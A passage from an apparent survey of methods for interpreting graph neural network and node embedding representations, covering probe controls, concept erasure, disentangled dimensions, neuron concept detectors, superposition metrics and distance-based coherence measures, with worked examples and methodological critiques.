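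*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that are a better example for graph studies to follow. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state of a language model will succeed. Transplants succeed more often when the state comes from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so the control probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

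On a graph, communities could take the place of positions. In an email network where everyone writes to everyone else in their own department and to nobody outside it, people in a department of five have degree 4, and people in a department of 20 have degree 19. If the vectors identify only the department, a probe can predict degree perfectly. It can also perfectly predict a random label that everyone in a department shares, so its selectivity is zero. The second control is useful in a real company, where degrees vary within departments. A probe can predict the real degrees better than degrees shuffled within each department only if the vectors distinguish well-connected people from their less connected colleagues. Applying this control to DeepWalk's vectors would test the location account of eigenvector centrality.

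In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed evaluating probes by description length, which accounts for how hard a property is to extract. Suppose a sender transmits a yes-or-no label for each of 1,000 nodes to a receiver who already has the vectors. Without using the vectors, sending balanced labels takes 1,000 bits. With them, a probe can train on the labels sent so far and predict the next ones, and a label to which it gave probability *p* takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the probe guesses for the first 50 labels, then predicts the rest with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the total is about 496 bits. If a probe on another set of vectors needs 500 labels to reach that accuracy, the total is about 735 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to extract from the first set of vectors.

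Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a related measure, which estimates how much information a learner with limited data could obtain. GIN's vectors did surprisingly well with 100 or 1,000 molecules and then stopped improving, while those of the other models improved with more data. Measuring accuracy at only one dataset size would not have shown this difference.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

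Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues write that if a probe can predict a property from a network's vectors, the property is useful for the network's task. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn against inferring this, citing language models that encoded properties they didn't need. The ClinTox results also give grounds for caution. In the GIN's second-to-last layer, the $R^2$ was 0.75 for average degree and 0.71 for spectral radius, another measure of connectivity. In the last layer, the probe for average degree failed to converge, and the $R^2$ for spectral radius was 0.07. If the network's decision depended mainly on spectral radius, its final layer should track that property more closely. Spectral radius could still make a smaller contribution, since the final layer has to combine everything that affects the decision.

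A more direct test is to erase the property from the vectors and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. It divides a model into an encoder *h* and a classifier *c*, removes the property *Z* from the vector $h(x)$, and compares *c*'s predictions before and after. If they don't change, the classifier probably wasn't using *Z*.

It is hard to remove one property from a representation without removing anything else. The original method, INLP, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) tested INLP on parts of speech in the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, but a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method instead calculates in one step how to remove everything a linear probe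 could use. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method changed the conclusion.

Erasure experiments need their own controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with removing random directions. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt performance on the main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP was not evidence that the model used the property. LEACE and a simpler method, mean projection, passed this check in all three cases.

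An additional problem on graphs is that a GCN can restore a structural property after someone has erased it, because its layers depend on the edges as well as on the vectors. In the six-node graph, for example, one layer can separate the nodes of degree 2 from those of degree 3, even if every node starts with the same number. Erasing degree from an early layer would therefore achieve little unless one erased it again after each later layer.

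The four studies with the most detailed probing experiments made different comparisons:

| Study | What it probed | Main comparison for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bonner and colleagues | Single nodes | Three ways of guessing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pairs of nodes, whole graphs | A network that doesn't use the links |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Whole molecules | Raw features and untrained networks |
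| Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues | Whole graphs | Other layers and architectures |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention control tasks with random labels and erasing a property from the representation, but their main experiments include neither, and they leave erasure to future work. Networks trained to carry out known algorithms, the subject of *MINAR* (2026), would be a good place to try erasure, because the algorithm specifies which intermediate quantities its steps need.

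Erasure can't separate properties as closely related as those in the grid-and-house graphs. Once no linear probe can detect the number of squares, no linear probe can give the right answer for every graph either, because the answer is correlated with that number. The network would therefore fail after the erasure even if it had never counted squares. A more informative test would be to change the input by attaching five separate squares to a random base, with no grid and no house. A network that counts squares should classify this graph as containing both patterns, while a network with separate detectors should not.

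## Do single dimensions of a representation stand for concepts?

A linear probe fits a direction in the embedding space along which a property changes, and that direction may combine all the coordinates. Vectors would be easier to interpret if each coordinate had its own meaning, but nothing in node2vec's training makes this likely, because its objective has the same value when all the vectors are rotated together.

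Two nodes are enough to show what a rotation does. Suppose *u* and *v* are colleagues, the first coordinate is 1 for people who work in sales, and the second is 1 for managers. Both colleagues work in sales, but only *v* is a manager. Turning both vectors 45 degrees anticlockwise gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of *u* | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Vector of *v* | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
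| Distance between them | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product | 1 | 1 |

The first coordinate now differs between *u* and *v*, although they work in the same department. Each new coordinate mixes the two facts. Distances and dot products stay the same with any number of coordinates, because a rotation is a matrix *R* for which $R^\top R$ is the identity, so

$$(Ru)^\top (Rv) = u^\top R^\top R\, v = u^\top v$$

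The rotated vectors contain the same information, and a linear probe could still find both facts, but neither fact has a coordinate to itself.

For a coordinate to have its own meaning, training has to treat the coordinates individually. ReLU does this by setting each negative coordinate to zero. Turning *u* clockwise instead gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU changes to (0.71, 0), so rotation can change what a network with ReLU computes. A penalty in the training objective can have a similar effect. But neither guarantees that a coordinate will stand for anything a person would recognize. Researchers have to check that separately, and some of their checks were very unlikely to give a bad result.

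### Matching coordinates to structural features

Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, try to explain each coordinate by properties such as degree, clustering coefficient and eccentricity, which is the distance to the farthest node. For each node, they multiply every coordinate by every property:

$$E = \frac{y\, f^\top}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

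Here *y* is the node's vector and *f* is the list of the node's properties, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The result, called the Explain matrix, has a row for each coordinate and a column for each property. A large entry is supposed to mean that the property defines the coordinate.

The formula can't show that one coordinate tracks degree and another tracks clustering, because each row of its matrix, before the division, is the same list of properties multiplied by one coordinate of the node's vector. Suppose a node has the vector (0.9, 0.3), a degree of 0.8 and a clustering coefficient of 0.2. Its rows before the division are (0.72, 0.18) and (0.24, 0.06), so degree is four times as large as clustering in both. In the karate club network, degree stands out for the instructor and the president, but they are the best-connected members, so it would stand out even if their vectors were random.

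Shafi and colleagues also propose XM, which adds two penalties to the training of an existing model. One pushes the entries in each column toward zero, and the other pushes the rows to be orthogonal. They judge the result by the nuclear norm of the Explain matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. They reason that a matrix with a low norm contains less noise. For SDNE on an email network, the norm fell from about 8 to about 1.6. They conclude that the Explain matrix can now be approximated with two rank-one matrices instead of eight.

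That conclusion doesn't fit the formula in the 2024 preprint. The product of one column and one row has rank one, and dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors makes its nuclear norm exactly 1 for every embedding. The reported values must come from a further step that rescales the matrix to between 0 and 1. If this step subtracts the smallest entry and divides by the range, the rank is still at most two. The norm would then mainly reflect whether a node's vector is concentrated in a few coordinates.

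The penalties have the same limitation. Before rescaling, the product of rows *i* and *j* is $y_i y_j / \lVert y\rVert^2$, which doesn't contain the properties. XM may well produce sparser vectors, and its accuracy at predicting links stayed within 2% of the original models' on average. But the nuclear norm couldn't have revealed that a coordinate has nothing to do with degree, whereas correlating each coordinate with each property across many nodes could.

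### Matching coordinates to communities

DINE links coordinates to groups of edges instead of numerical properties. Piaggesi and colleagues measure how much coordinate *d* helps to predict an edge between *u* and *v* from the vectors' products:

$$\mu_d(u,v) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} u_j v_j \;-\; \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{j\neq d} u_j v_j$$

*D* is the number of coordinates. The edges with positive $\mu_d$ form the subgraph that explains coordinate *d*. In the example of the two colleagues, the products are 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, so $\mu_1$ is 0.5 and $\mu_2$ is −0.5. After the 45-degree rotation, the products are 0 and 1, and the two values swap. The edge moves from the first coordinate's explanation to the second's, although the model's prediction for it stays the same. DeepWalk's training doesn't favor one rotation over another, so these subgraphs partly depend on which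 rotation it happened to produce.

DINE therefore replaces each vector with a new one whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. It trains a small network to compress the original vector into the new one and then reconstruct the original. One penalty reduces overlap between the nodes that different coordinates cover, and another prevents any coordinate from being empty.

Piaggesi and colleagues score a coordinate by comparing its subgraph with communities found by the Louvain algorithm, which looks for densely connected groups of nodes. If the subgraph has 60 edges and 45 of them lie in a community of 90 edges, the precision is 0.75 and the recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two into 0.6. A coordinate's score is its F1 score for the community it matches best, and the overall score is the average for the best coordinates that together cover 90% of the graph's edges.

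| Graph | Community score, DeepWalk | Community score, with DINE | Link prediction (AUC), DeepWalk | Link prediction (AUC), with DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.433 | 0.641 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| PubMed | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| Blog | 0.432 | 0.590 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Flickr | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.759 |
| Wiki | 0.445 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.905 |

DINE could have done badly on this score, because training never uses the Louvain communities, and a rival method could also do well on it. SPINE, which aims only for sparse vectors, scored higher than DINE on PubMed, Blog and Flickr, though it was worse at predicting links on all five graphs. But the table reports the best results over several vector lengths, so a method's best community score and its best link prediction may come from different vectors. The table also gives no chance level for the scores. A coordinate whose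 subgraph was the entire graph would score 0.33 if the largest community held a fifth of the edges, so part of DeepWalk's 0.43 may not show that its coordinates match communities.

### Training for separate dimensions

Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, build the separation into the original training. Their method, DiSeNE, combines a random-walk objective like node2vec's with a penalty for dimensions that cover the same structure:

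$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \sum_{d}\sum_{l}\big[\cos(F_{:,d},\,F_{:,l}) - \delta_{d,l}\big]$$

The column $F_{:,d}$ lists how strongly each node belongs to the structure of dimension *d*, and $\delta_{d,l}$ is 1 if $d = l$ and 0 otherwise. An entropy term again prevents empty dimensions.

To save computation, DiSeNE approximates $F_{ud}$ by $h_d(u)\sum_v h_d(v)$, where $h_d(u)$ is node *u*'s value on dimension *d*. The sum is the same for every node, so each column of *F* is the corresponding column of coordinates multiplied by a constant. The penalty therefore measures the overlap between coordinates. For the two colleagues, the cosine between the two columns is 0.71 before the 45-degree turn and 0.45 after it. Unlike DeepWalk's objective, DiSeNE's has a better value for one rotation than for the other.

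The orthogonality penalty can give the coordinates a meaning when they are also non-negative, which they are in DINE and which DiSeNE's entropy term seems to require. Orthogonality alone isn't enough, because any set of vectors can be rotated until its columns are orthogonal without changing the dot products. But two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no node has a positive value in both, so the penalty pushes each node toward a single dimension. The random-walk objective pushes nearby nodes toward the same dimension. Together, they effectively divide the graph into communities, which explains why the dimensions match communities so well.

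DiSeNE's evaluation also measures plausibility. Piaggesi and colleagues attach 32 cliques, each with ten fully connected nodes, to a random graph. They train a classifier on the vectors and use SHAP, a standard explanation method, to measure how much each dimension matters to a prediction. Plausibility is high if the important dimensions correspond to the clique that contains the node or edge in question. In the table, the first two columns give the match with communities, and the last two give the plausibility of link predictions and node classifications on a Barabási–Albert graph with cliques.

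| Vectors | Cora | Protein graph | Links | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.363 | 0.281 | 0.173 | 0.146 |
| DeepWalk with DINE | 0.511 | 0.569 | 0.744 | 0.320 |
| DiSeNE with a graph convolution | 0.834 | 0.515 | 0.936 | 0.813 |

The cliques are a better test than the Louvain communities because they were deliberately planted in the graphs. A method can also fail this test, as DINE's node classifications did. The paper also measures whether a node's value on a dimension rises as the node gets closer to that dimension's subgraph. It compares the result with that for randomly matched dimensions and subgraphs, which is a useful control. The InfWalk method scored about 1 on all the graphs, meaning the real pairs did no better than the random ones.

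However, all these tests give high scores to dimensions that stand for particular places in the graph. The planted structures are cliques or similar dense groups, which suit a method that divides a graph into communities. A dimension that was high for every bridge node and low for all others would have a clear meaning but score badly. The results support the claim that training can make dimensions stand for membership of a community, but they do not show whether it can make them stand for roles, such as being a bridge node.

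### Neurons as concept detectors

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues trained ordinary GINs and GCNs to classify whole graphs, with no penalty for overlapping dimensions. They then looked for a logical description of each neuron, meaning one coordinate of the node vectors in a given layer. The descriptions combine simple statements, such as "is a carbon atom" or "is next to an oxygen atom", with "and", "or" and "not".

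Let *C* be the set of nodes for which a description is true and *A* the set on which the neuron's value exceeds a threshold. The description's score is

$$\frac{|C \cap A|}{|C \cup A|} \times \text{share of the neuron's total activation that falls on } C$$

Suppose a description is true of five atoms in a molecule, and the neuron is active on four atoms, three of them among those five. The first factor is 3/6. If 80% of the neuron's activation falls on the five atoms, the score is 3/6 × 0.8 = 0.4. A search tries many combinations of statements and thresholds, averages each one's score over the dataset, and keeps the best description. That description's average score is the neuron's interpretability.

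In a network trained on MUTAG to recognize molecules that cause mutations, one neuron responded to NO₂ groups, which chemists know as a sign of mutagenicity, with a score of 0.93. At least two other neurons also detected NO₂ groups, so one concept can occupy several coordinates. In a network that distinguished action films from romances, many neurons had a perfect score of 1 for descriptions that used only node degree. One neuron was active on nodes with degree 7 or less and counted toward "action", while another was active on nodes with degree 5 or less and counted toward "romance".

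Xuanyuan and colleagues also found that, on MUTAG and a set of Reddit discussions, the neurons that mattered most to the predictions had scores of only around 0.5. They consider this good enough for an explanation, but a neuron with a score of 0.5 often responds where its description is false or fails to respond where it is true. Scores also fell with longer training. Two MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data were equally accurate on test molecules, but the neurons in the network with less training were much more interpretable.

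The score can show that a neuron has no good description, and for many neurons it did. It is weaker evidence that the networks *learned* concepts, because the search picks the best of many descriptions. Even a meaningless neuron will score above zero, and the paper doesn't report what score to expect by chance. If neurons are easiest to describe early in training, some of their meaning probably comes from the input and the architecture rather than from training, like the information about degree in an untrained GCN. Scoring neurons in untrained networks, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested with probes, would show how much training adds.

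### Words instead of coordinates

The method of Serra and colleagues, iGNN, avoids the rotation problem by attaching words to a node's whole vector. It works on graphs of users and products in which each edge carries a review and a rating. The model assigns each user to a mixture of 50 user clusters and each product to a mixture of 30 product clusters, and every pair of clusters has its own distribution over words. The probability that word *w* describes user *i* is

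$$p(w \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k,\ell}\theta_{i,k}\,\beta_{k,\ell,w}$$

where $x_i$ is the user's vector, $\theta_{i,k}$ is the user's weight in cluster *k*, $\beta_{k,\ell,w}$ is the probability of the word for user cluster *k* and product cluster *ℓ*, and *L* is the number of product clusters. Training rewards the model both for predicting ratings and for giving the reviews' actual words a high probability. On 12 categories of Amazon products, its rating predictions were the best or joint best of eight methods in nine.

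To evaluate the descriptions, Serra and colleagues compare a node's 15 most probable words with the words in its reviews. They use two measures. The first is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists. The second is how close the words are in meaning. They rescale both measures so that the lowest value in a dataset becomes 0 and the highest 1.

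The rescaling hides how good the match is. One node from the pet supplies data has a rescaled Jaccard score of 0.943. Its two lists, which the paper prints, have 15 and 25 words and share nine, so the similarity before rescaling is 9/31, or 0.29. The shared words include "good", "look", "thing" and "work", which could describe almost any product. The best node in a dataset always gets a score of 1, so the rescaled scores would look much the same even if all the descriptions were poor.

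Serra and colleagues treat high scores as a sign of success, but they also take the lower Jaccard scores as confirmation that the descriptions don't merely repeat the reviews, so it's hard to see what result would have counted against the method. They acknowledge that the field lacks accepted measures for evaluating such descriptions. It would still have helped to make a simple comparison, such as scoring each node's words against another node's reviews or against the 15 most common words in the category. People could also try to match descriptions to nodes.

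### When features share directions

None of these methods can give every concept its own coordinate if there are more concepts than coordinates. A network may then store several features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) measure superposition in networks trained on artificial graphs. They treat a feature as a direction in the embedding space that supports a prediction, and find these directions either with linear probes or by averaging the vectors of all graphs in a class.

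They stack the *k* directions as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$. The effective rank estimates how many dimensions the features really use, and the superposition index (SI) gives the number of features per dimension:

$$\text{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{SI} = \frac{k}{\text{EffRank}}$$

If three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, the effective rank is 2 and the SI is 1.5. If two of them point the same way and the third is perpendicular, the effective rank is 1.97 and the SI is 1.52. The index hardly changes, although the second arrangement makes two of the features indistinguishable.

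A second measure, the Welch-normalized overlap (WNO), catches the difference by looking at angles. It takes the average squared cosine between pairs of features and places it on a scale where 0 is the smallest overlap possible and 1 is what random directions would give:

$$\text{WNO} = 1 - \frac{1/r - \overline{\cos^2}}{1/r - \mu_*^2}, \qquad \mu_*^2 = \max\Big(0, \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here *r* is the effective rank, rounded up. For the evenly spaced directions, the average squared cosine is 0.25, which equals the minimum $\mu_*^2$, so WNO is 0. For the other arrangement it is 0.33. Rotating all the directions together changes neither SI nor WNO, so both can measure how well a network separates its features even if the coordinates have no meaning.

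Pertl and colleagues' first dataset consists of chains of 20 nodes, each of which is blank or has one of 16 types. The network has to identify which types occur on two neighbouring nodes. As the vectors got longer, the overlap between features fell, rose when the vectors had about as many coordinates as there were types, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues suggest that around this point the network uses the extra coordinates to form new features before spreading them out. In the longest vectors, the features of whole graphs came close to the ideal arrangement, but those of single nodes often overlapped about as much as random directions. A network can apparently leave features mixed in the node vectors and separate them only when it combines the nodes.

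Overlap can have causes other than lack of room. The second dataset from Pertl and colleagues contains triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, joined by short paths. One label is true if a graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, the other if it contains both a square and a pentagon. The only input for each node is its degree. The vectors have 16 coordinates for four kinds of cycle, so each kind could have its own coordinate. They trained each architecture 250 times and counted how often the directions for different cycles nearly coincided, with an absolute cosine above 0.9. Pooling combines the node vectors into one vector for the graph, here by taking the mean or the maximum of each coordinate.

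| Network | Pooling | Nodes: at least one pair coincides | Nodes: all pairs coincide | Graphs: at least one pair coincides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Maximum | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Maximum | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Maximum | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |

Triangles most often shared a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing. To detect a cycle, a network has to combine information from short walks that return to their starting point, and cycles of similar length involve many of the same walks.

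The network may also have trouble telling the cycles apart. Message passing can't distinguish a plain triangle from a plain hexagon, because every node in either has two neighbours, which have two neighbours each, and so on. In these graphs, it can distinguish them only through the one node in each cycle that also links to the rest of the graph. Pertl and colleagues also accept any probe with an AUC of at least 0.60, so two weak probes could both be detecting that a node is on *some* cycle. Their directions would then coincide without the network having stored two separate features in one direction.

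### What brings features closer to the coordinates

Pertl and colleagues argue that taking the maximum makes a network less likely to use the same coordinate for two kinds of cycle, because a large value for one would hide the other and the network couldn't detect that both were present. The GCN results support this, but the GAT and GIN results partly contradict it. For GAT and GIN, the share of runs with at least one coinciding pair fell by only one and three percentage points at the node level, which could be chance, and rose at the graph level.

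How a network combines nodes also affects whether features line up with single coordinates. Pertl and colleagues used a family of operations with a parameter *p*, which runs from the mean at *p* = 1 toward the maximum as *p* grows. They measured alignment by dividing the largest absolute entry of a feature's direction by the direction's length. The result is 1 if the feature lies along one coordinate and 0.71 if it lies halfway between two. Unlike SI and WNO, this measure is meant to change under rotation.

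On the chains of typed nodes, alignment rose when *p* was above 1, apart from some dips in the shorter vectors. This is because the mean treats all rotations alike, as in the rotation argument, whereas with a higher *p* the training update to each entry is proportional to $|x|^{p-1}$. With *p* = 4, an entry of 2 gets eight times the update of an entry of 1 in the same coordinate. Large entries therefore tend to grow further, which concentrates a feature in fewer coordinates. Using *p* above 1 in the last message-passing layer aligned the features of both nodes and graphs, while using it only in the final pooling step mainly affected graphs.

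In some runs, the network left coordinates unused, and the graph vectors occupied fewer dimensions than there were features, so some features had to share dimensions. One cause is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If a coordinate is negative for every graph in the data, that dimension disappears. This happened more often in GIN than in GCN, and more often with short vectors. Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which only shrinks negative numbers, made it much rarer.

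Pertl and colleagues recommend somewhat longer vectors, LeakyReLU and moderately sharp pooling, and write that these choices improve interpretability without reducing accuracy. They base this on features overlapping less or aligning better with coordinates, and didn't test whether people or other interpretation methods can then interpret the vectors better. SI and WNO also depend on a list of features to look for. With artificial graphs, the researchers know which concepts the task requires, but a network trained on real data may use the same directions for features nobody thought to list, which would make its superposition index too low.

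## Do distances between representations reflect relations between nodes?

Rotating all the vectors together can change their values in individual dimensions but not the distances between them. Some applications also use these distances directly, such as a music service that suggests the artists whose vectors are closest to a given artist's. Papanikou and Pitoura's TACENR searches for features that predict how similar one node's vector is to those of other nodes. Another approach is to start from a relation, such as closeness in the graph, and measure how well the distances reflect it.

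The simplest check is to inspect the representations visually. *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an interactive tool that compares the distance between two nodes' vectors with how little their neighbourhoods overlap and how much their attributes differ. A developer can select a cluster of vectors and see whether its nodes share neighbours or attributes. This helps developers find unexpected patterns, but comparing many models or relations requires a numerical score.

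### Rank correlation

In *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings*, Jin and colleagues use Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. For each node, they rank all the other nodes by similarity in the graph and again by similarity of their vectors. With *n* other nodes,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in which the node that is more similar in the graph also has the closer vector, and *D* is the number of pairs in the opposite order. The invented vectors for the six-node graph give these values for node *a*:

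| Node | Distance from *a*'s vector | Shortest-path similarity to *a* | Same degree as *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1.12 | 1 | 0 |
| *d* | 3.04 | 0.67 | 0 |
| *e* | 4.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| *f* | 4.12 | 0.33 | 1 |

The five nodes form ten pairs. For shortest-path similarity, eight pairs are in the right order and none are in the wrong order. The other two, *b*–*c* and *e*–*f*, are ties, so τ is 0.8. For "same degree", six pairs differ in similarity. Two of them, *b*–*c* and *b*–*d*, are in the right order. The other four are in the wrong order because *e* and *f* have the same degree as *a* but lie farther from it than *c* and *d* do. So τ is (2 − 4)/10, or −0.2.

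Ties make it hard to compare τ between relations. Suppose a Cora paper has four links, and the vectors of the four linked papers are closer to its vector than all the others are. No embedding could separate linked from unlinked papers better, but only 10,812 of the about 3.7 million pairs of other papers contain one linked and one unlinked paper, so τ is 0.003. A common version of τ that adjusts for ties gives about 0.05. A low τ can therefore mean that distances between the vectors don't reflect the relation, or just that the relation has few distinct values.

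Jin and colleagues compared 11 methods on three kinds of role from sociology. Two nodes are structurally equivalent if they have the same neighbours, like *a* and *b*, setting aside the link between them. They are automorphically equivalent if swapping nodes can put one in the other's place without changing the graph, like *a* and *f*. Regular equivalence is looser and requires only that two nodes relate in the same way to equivalent nodes. Jin and colleagues used up to 16 artificial and four real networks for the first two kinds, but only five artificial ones for regular equivalence.

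Despite its name, structural equivalence depends on proximity, since structurally equivalent nodes are at most two edges apart. The vectors of node2vec and LINE, another proximity method, matched it best. Both did poorly on automorphic equivalence, while GraphWave, xNetMF and SEGK, which are designed to capture roles, did well. This is evidence against Grover and Leskovec's claim that node2vec can capture roles, because Jin and colleagues had set *q* to 4 to favour roles. But both kinds of method did about equally well on a lollipop-shaped graph, whose equivalent nodes are also close together.

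The choice of distance matters too. For regular equivalence, node degree, DRNE and GraphWave did best with Euclidean distance, while a histogram of nearby degrees, MultiLENS and struc2vec did best with cosine similarity. Of the invented vectors *b*, *d*, *e* and *f*, *b* is the closest to *c* by Euclidean distance but the farthest by angle, and *f* is the closest by angle. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking if all vectors have length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

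### Neighbourhoods of rising order

A single correlation doesn't show which kinds of closeness the distances reflect. Shakespeare and Roth separate these kinds by order in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through $n$-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*. They build two networks of musical artists with data from the streaming service Deezer, one based on playlists and the other on listening sessions. First-order proximity is how much more often two artists occur together than chance would predict. Second-order proximity is how similar two artists' lists of first-order neighbours are, and is measured only between artists with no first-order link. A higher order repeats the comparison with the second-order network. They divide each order into four classes, from weak to strong, and add a control class of unrelated pairs.

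For each artist, they expand a circle around the artist's vector and record how quickly it captures the members of each class. Their score is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the classes' distributions, so it is high if each strength of proximity has its own typical range of distances.

| Model | Sessions: first order | Second | Higher | Playlists: first order | Second | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
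| SVD | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| SDNE, mainly second-order | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| SDNE, more first-order | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| node2vec | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| DeepWalk | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

SVD, which factorizes the first-order matrix directly, has the highest score in five of the six columns. Shakespeare and Roth chose the settings of DeepWalk and node2vec by this same score, which should have helped those two methods. They recommend SVD for applications that need interpretable distances.

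But SVD's lead on second-order proximity is close to guaranteed. The study defines second-order proximity as the cosine between two artists' rows in the first-order matrix. The cosine between their SVD vectors equals this value if SVD keeps all its dimensions, and approximates it if SVD keeps fewer. SVD's first-order results are more informative, although first-order and second-order proximity are correlated, at about 0.64 and 0.63 on average in the two networks.

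The score also ignores the order of the classes. It measures only how much the distributions differ, so it would be just as high if the strongest ties had the largest distances and the weakest ties the smallest. However, Shakespeare and Roth also plot how strongly each class is attracted to its artist, which would reveal such a reversal.

The published counts show a further problem with the session network. Its 2,681 artists form 3,592,540 pairs. The second-order and higher-order networks together contain 3,592,463 of these, so at most 77 pairs can be in the control class. The second-order network excludes first-order pairs, so nearly all of those must also be in the higher-order network. The higher-order score for sessions therefore partly reflects pairs of artists who occur together directly.

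### Relation coherence

Kendall's τ compares two nodes at a time from the viewpoint of a third. Lin and colleagues turn such a comparison into a definition of what it means for vectors to capture a relation. They take three nodes *u*, *v* and *v′*, where *v* is at least as similar to *u* as *v′* is. With *s* for similarity under the relation and *d* for distance between vectors, the vectors are coherent with the relation if, for every such triplet,

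$$s(u,v) > s(u,v') \;\Rightarrow\; d(u,v) < d(u,v')$$

$$s(u,v) = s(u,v') \;\Rightarrow\; d(u,v) = d(u,v')$$

The definition doesn't require similar nodes to be within any fixed distance, because one model may spread its vectors much more widely than another.

With *a* as the query node *u*, eight of the ten pairs satisfy the strict conditions for shortest-path similarity. The other two pairs are ties, and they fail. For example, *b* and *c* are both one edge from *a*, but their vectors are 1.00 and 1.12 away from *a*'s vector. Trained vectors almost never have exactly equal distances, so a definition this strict would count most ties as failures.

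Lin and colleagues therefore define weak relation coherence, which has a tolerance δ for similarity and a tolerance ε for distance:

$$s(u,v) - s(u,v') > \delta \;\Rightarrow\; d(u,v) < d(u,v')$$

$$s(u,v) - s(u,v') < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; d(u,v) < d(u,v') + \epsilon$$

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, all ten pairs pass for shortest-path similarity, because the tied nodes' distances differ by only about 0.12. For "same degree", only two of the six differing pairs are in the right order, as before, and only one of the four ties passes. For example, *b* and *e* both have *a*'s degree, but their distances from *a* differ by 3.

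The weak definition still requires equally similar nodes to lie at nearly equal distances, which is hard to satisfy when a relation has many ties. It also depends on scale. Multiplying all the vectors by ten would turn a gap of 0.12 into 1.2, and the two ties would fail again.

### The seven relations

NCI estimates weak coherence from samples of nodes. Lin and colleagues use it with seven relations, three of which describe proximity:

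- **Link** is the weight that a GCN gives to the edge between two nodes, and is 0 if they have no edge.
- **Shortest path** is (*D* − *d* + 1)/*D*, where *d* is the number of edges between the nodes and *D* is the largest such number in the graph. Nodes with no path between them get 0.
- **PageRank** is the share of time that a random walker who keeps restarting at *u* spends at *v*.

The fourth relation, neighbour degrees, concerns the nodes' roles. It counts how many of each node's neighbours have each degree and takes the cosine between two nodes' counts. The other three relations use labels or attributes. One is the cosine between two nodes' own attributes, another compares the average attributes of their neighbours, and the last compares their neighbours' labels.

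These are the similarities to *a* in the six-node graph, with a restart probability of 0.15 for PageRank:

| Relation | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| PageRank | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Neighbour degrees | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The three proximity relations rank *b* and *c* differently. Link ranks *b* higher because *c* has more edges, PageRank ranks *c* higher because more walks pass through it, and shortest path ranks them equally. Neighbour degrees puts the nodes in the same two groups as "same degree", but its values differ by only 0.05. That is less than the tolerance of 0.1, so weak coherence doesn't require *b* to be closer than *c* under this relation. A fixed tolerance is therefore stricter for some relations than for others.

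Lin and colleagues describe the seven measures as examples and say that users can add their own. A new measure needs checking before use, because its name may not match what it measures. For example, Jin and colleagues found that earlier research had used "vertex similarity" as the correct answer for regular equivalence, although it mostly reflected how near two nodes were in the graph.

### From triplets to a score

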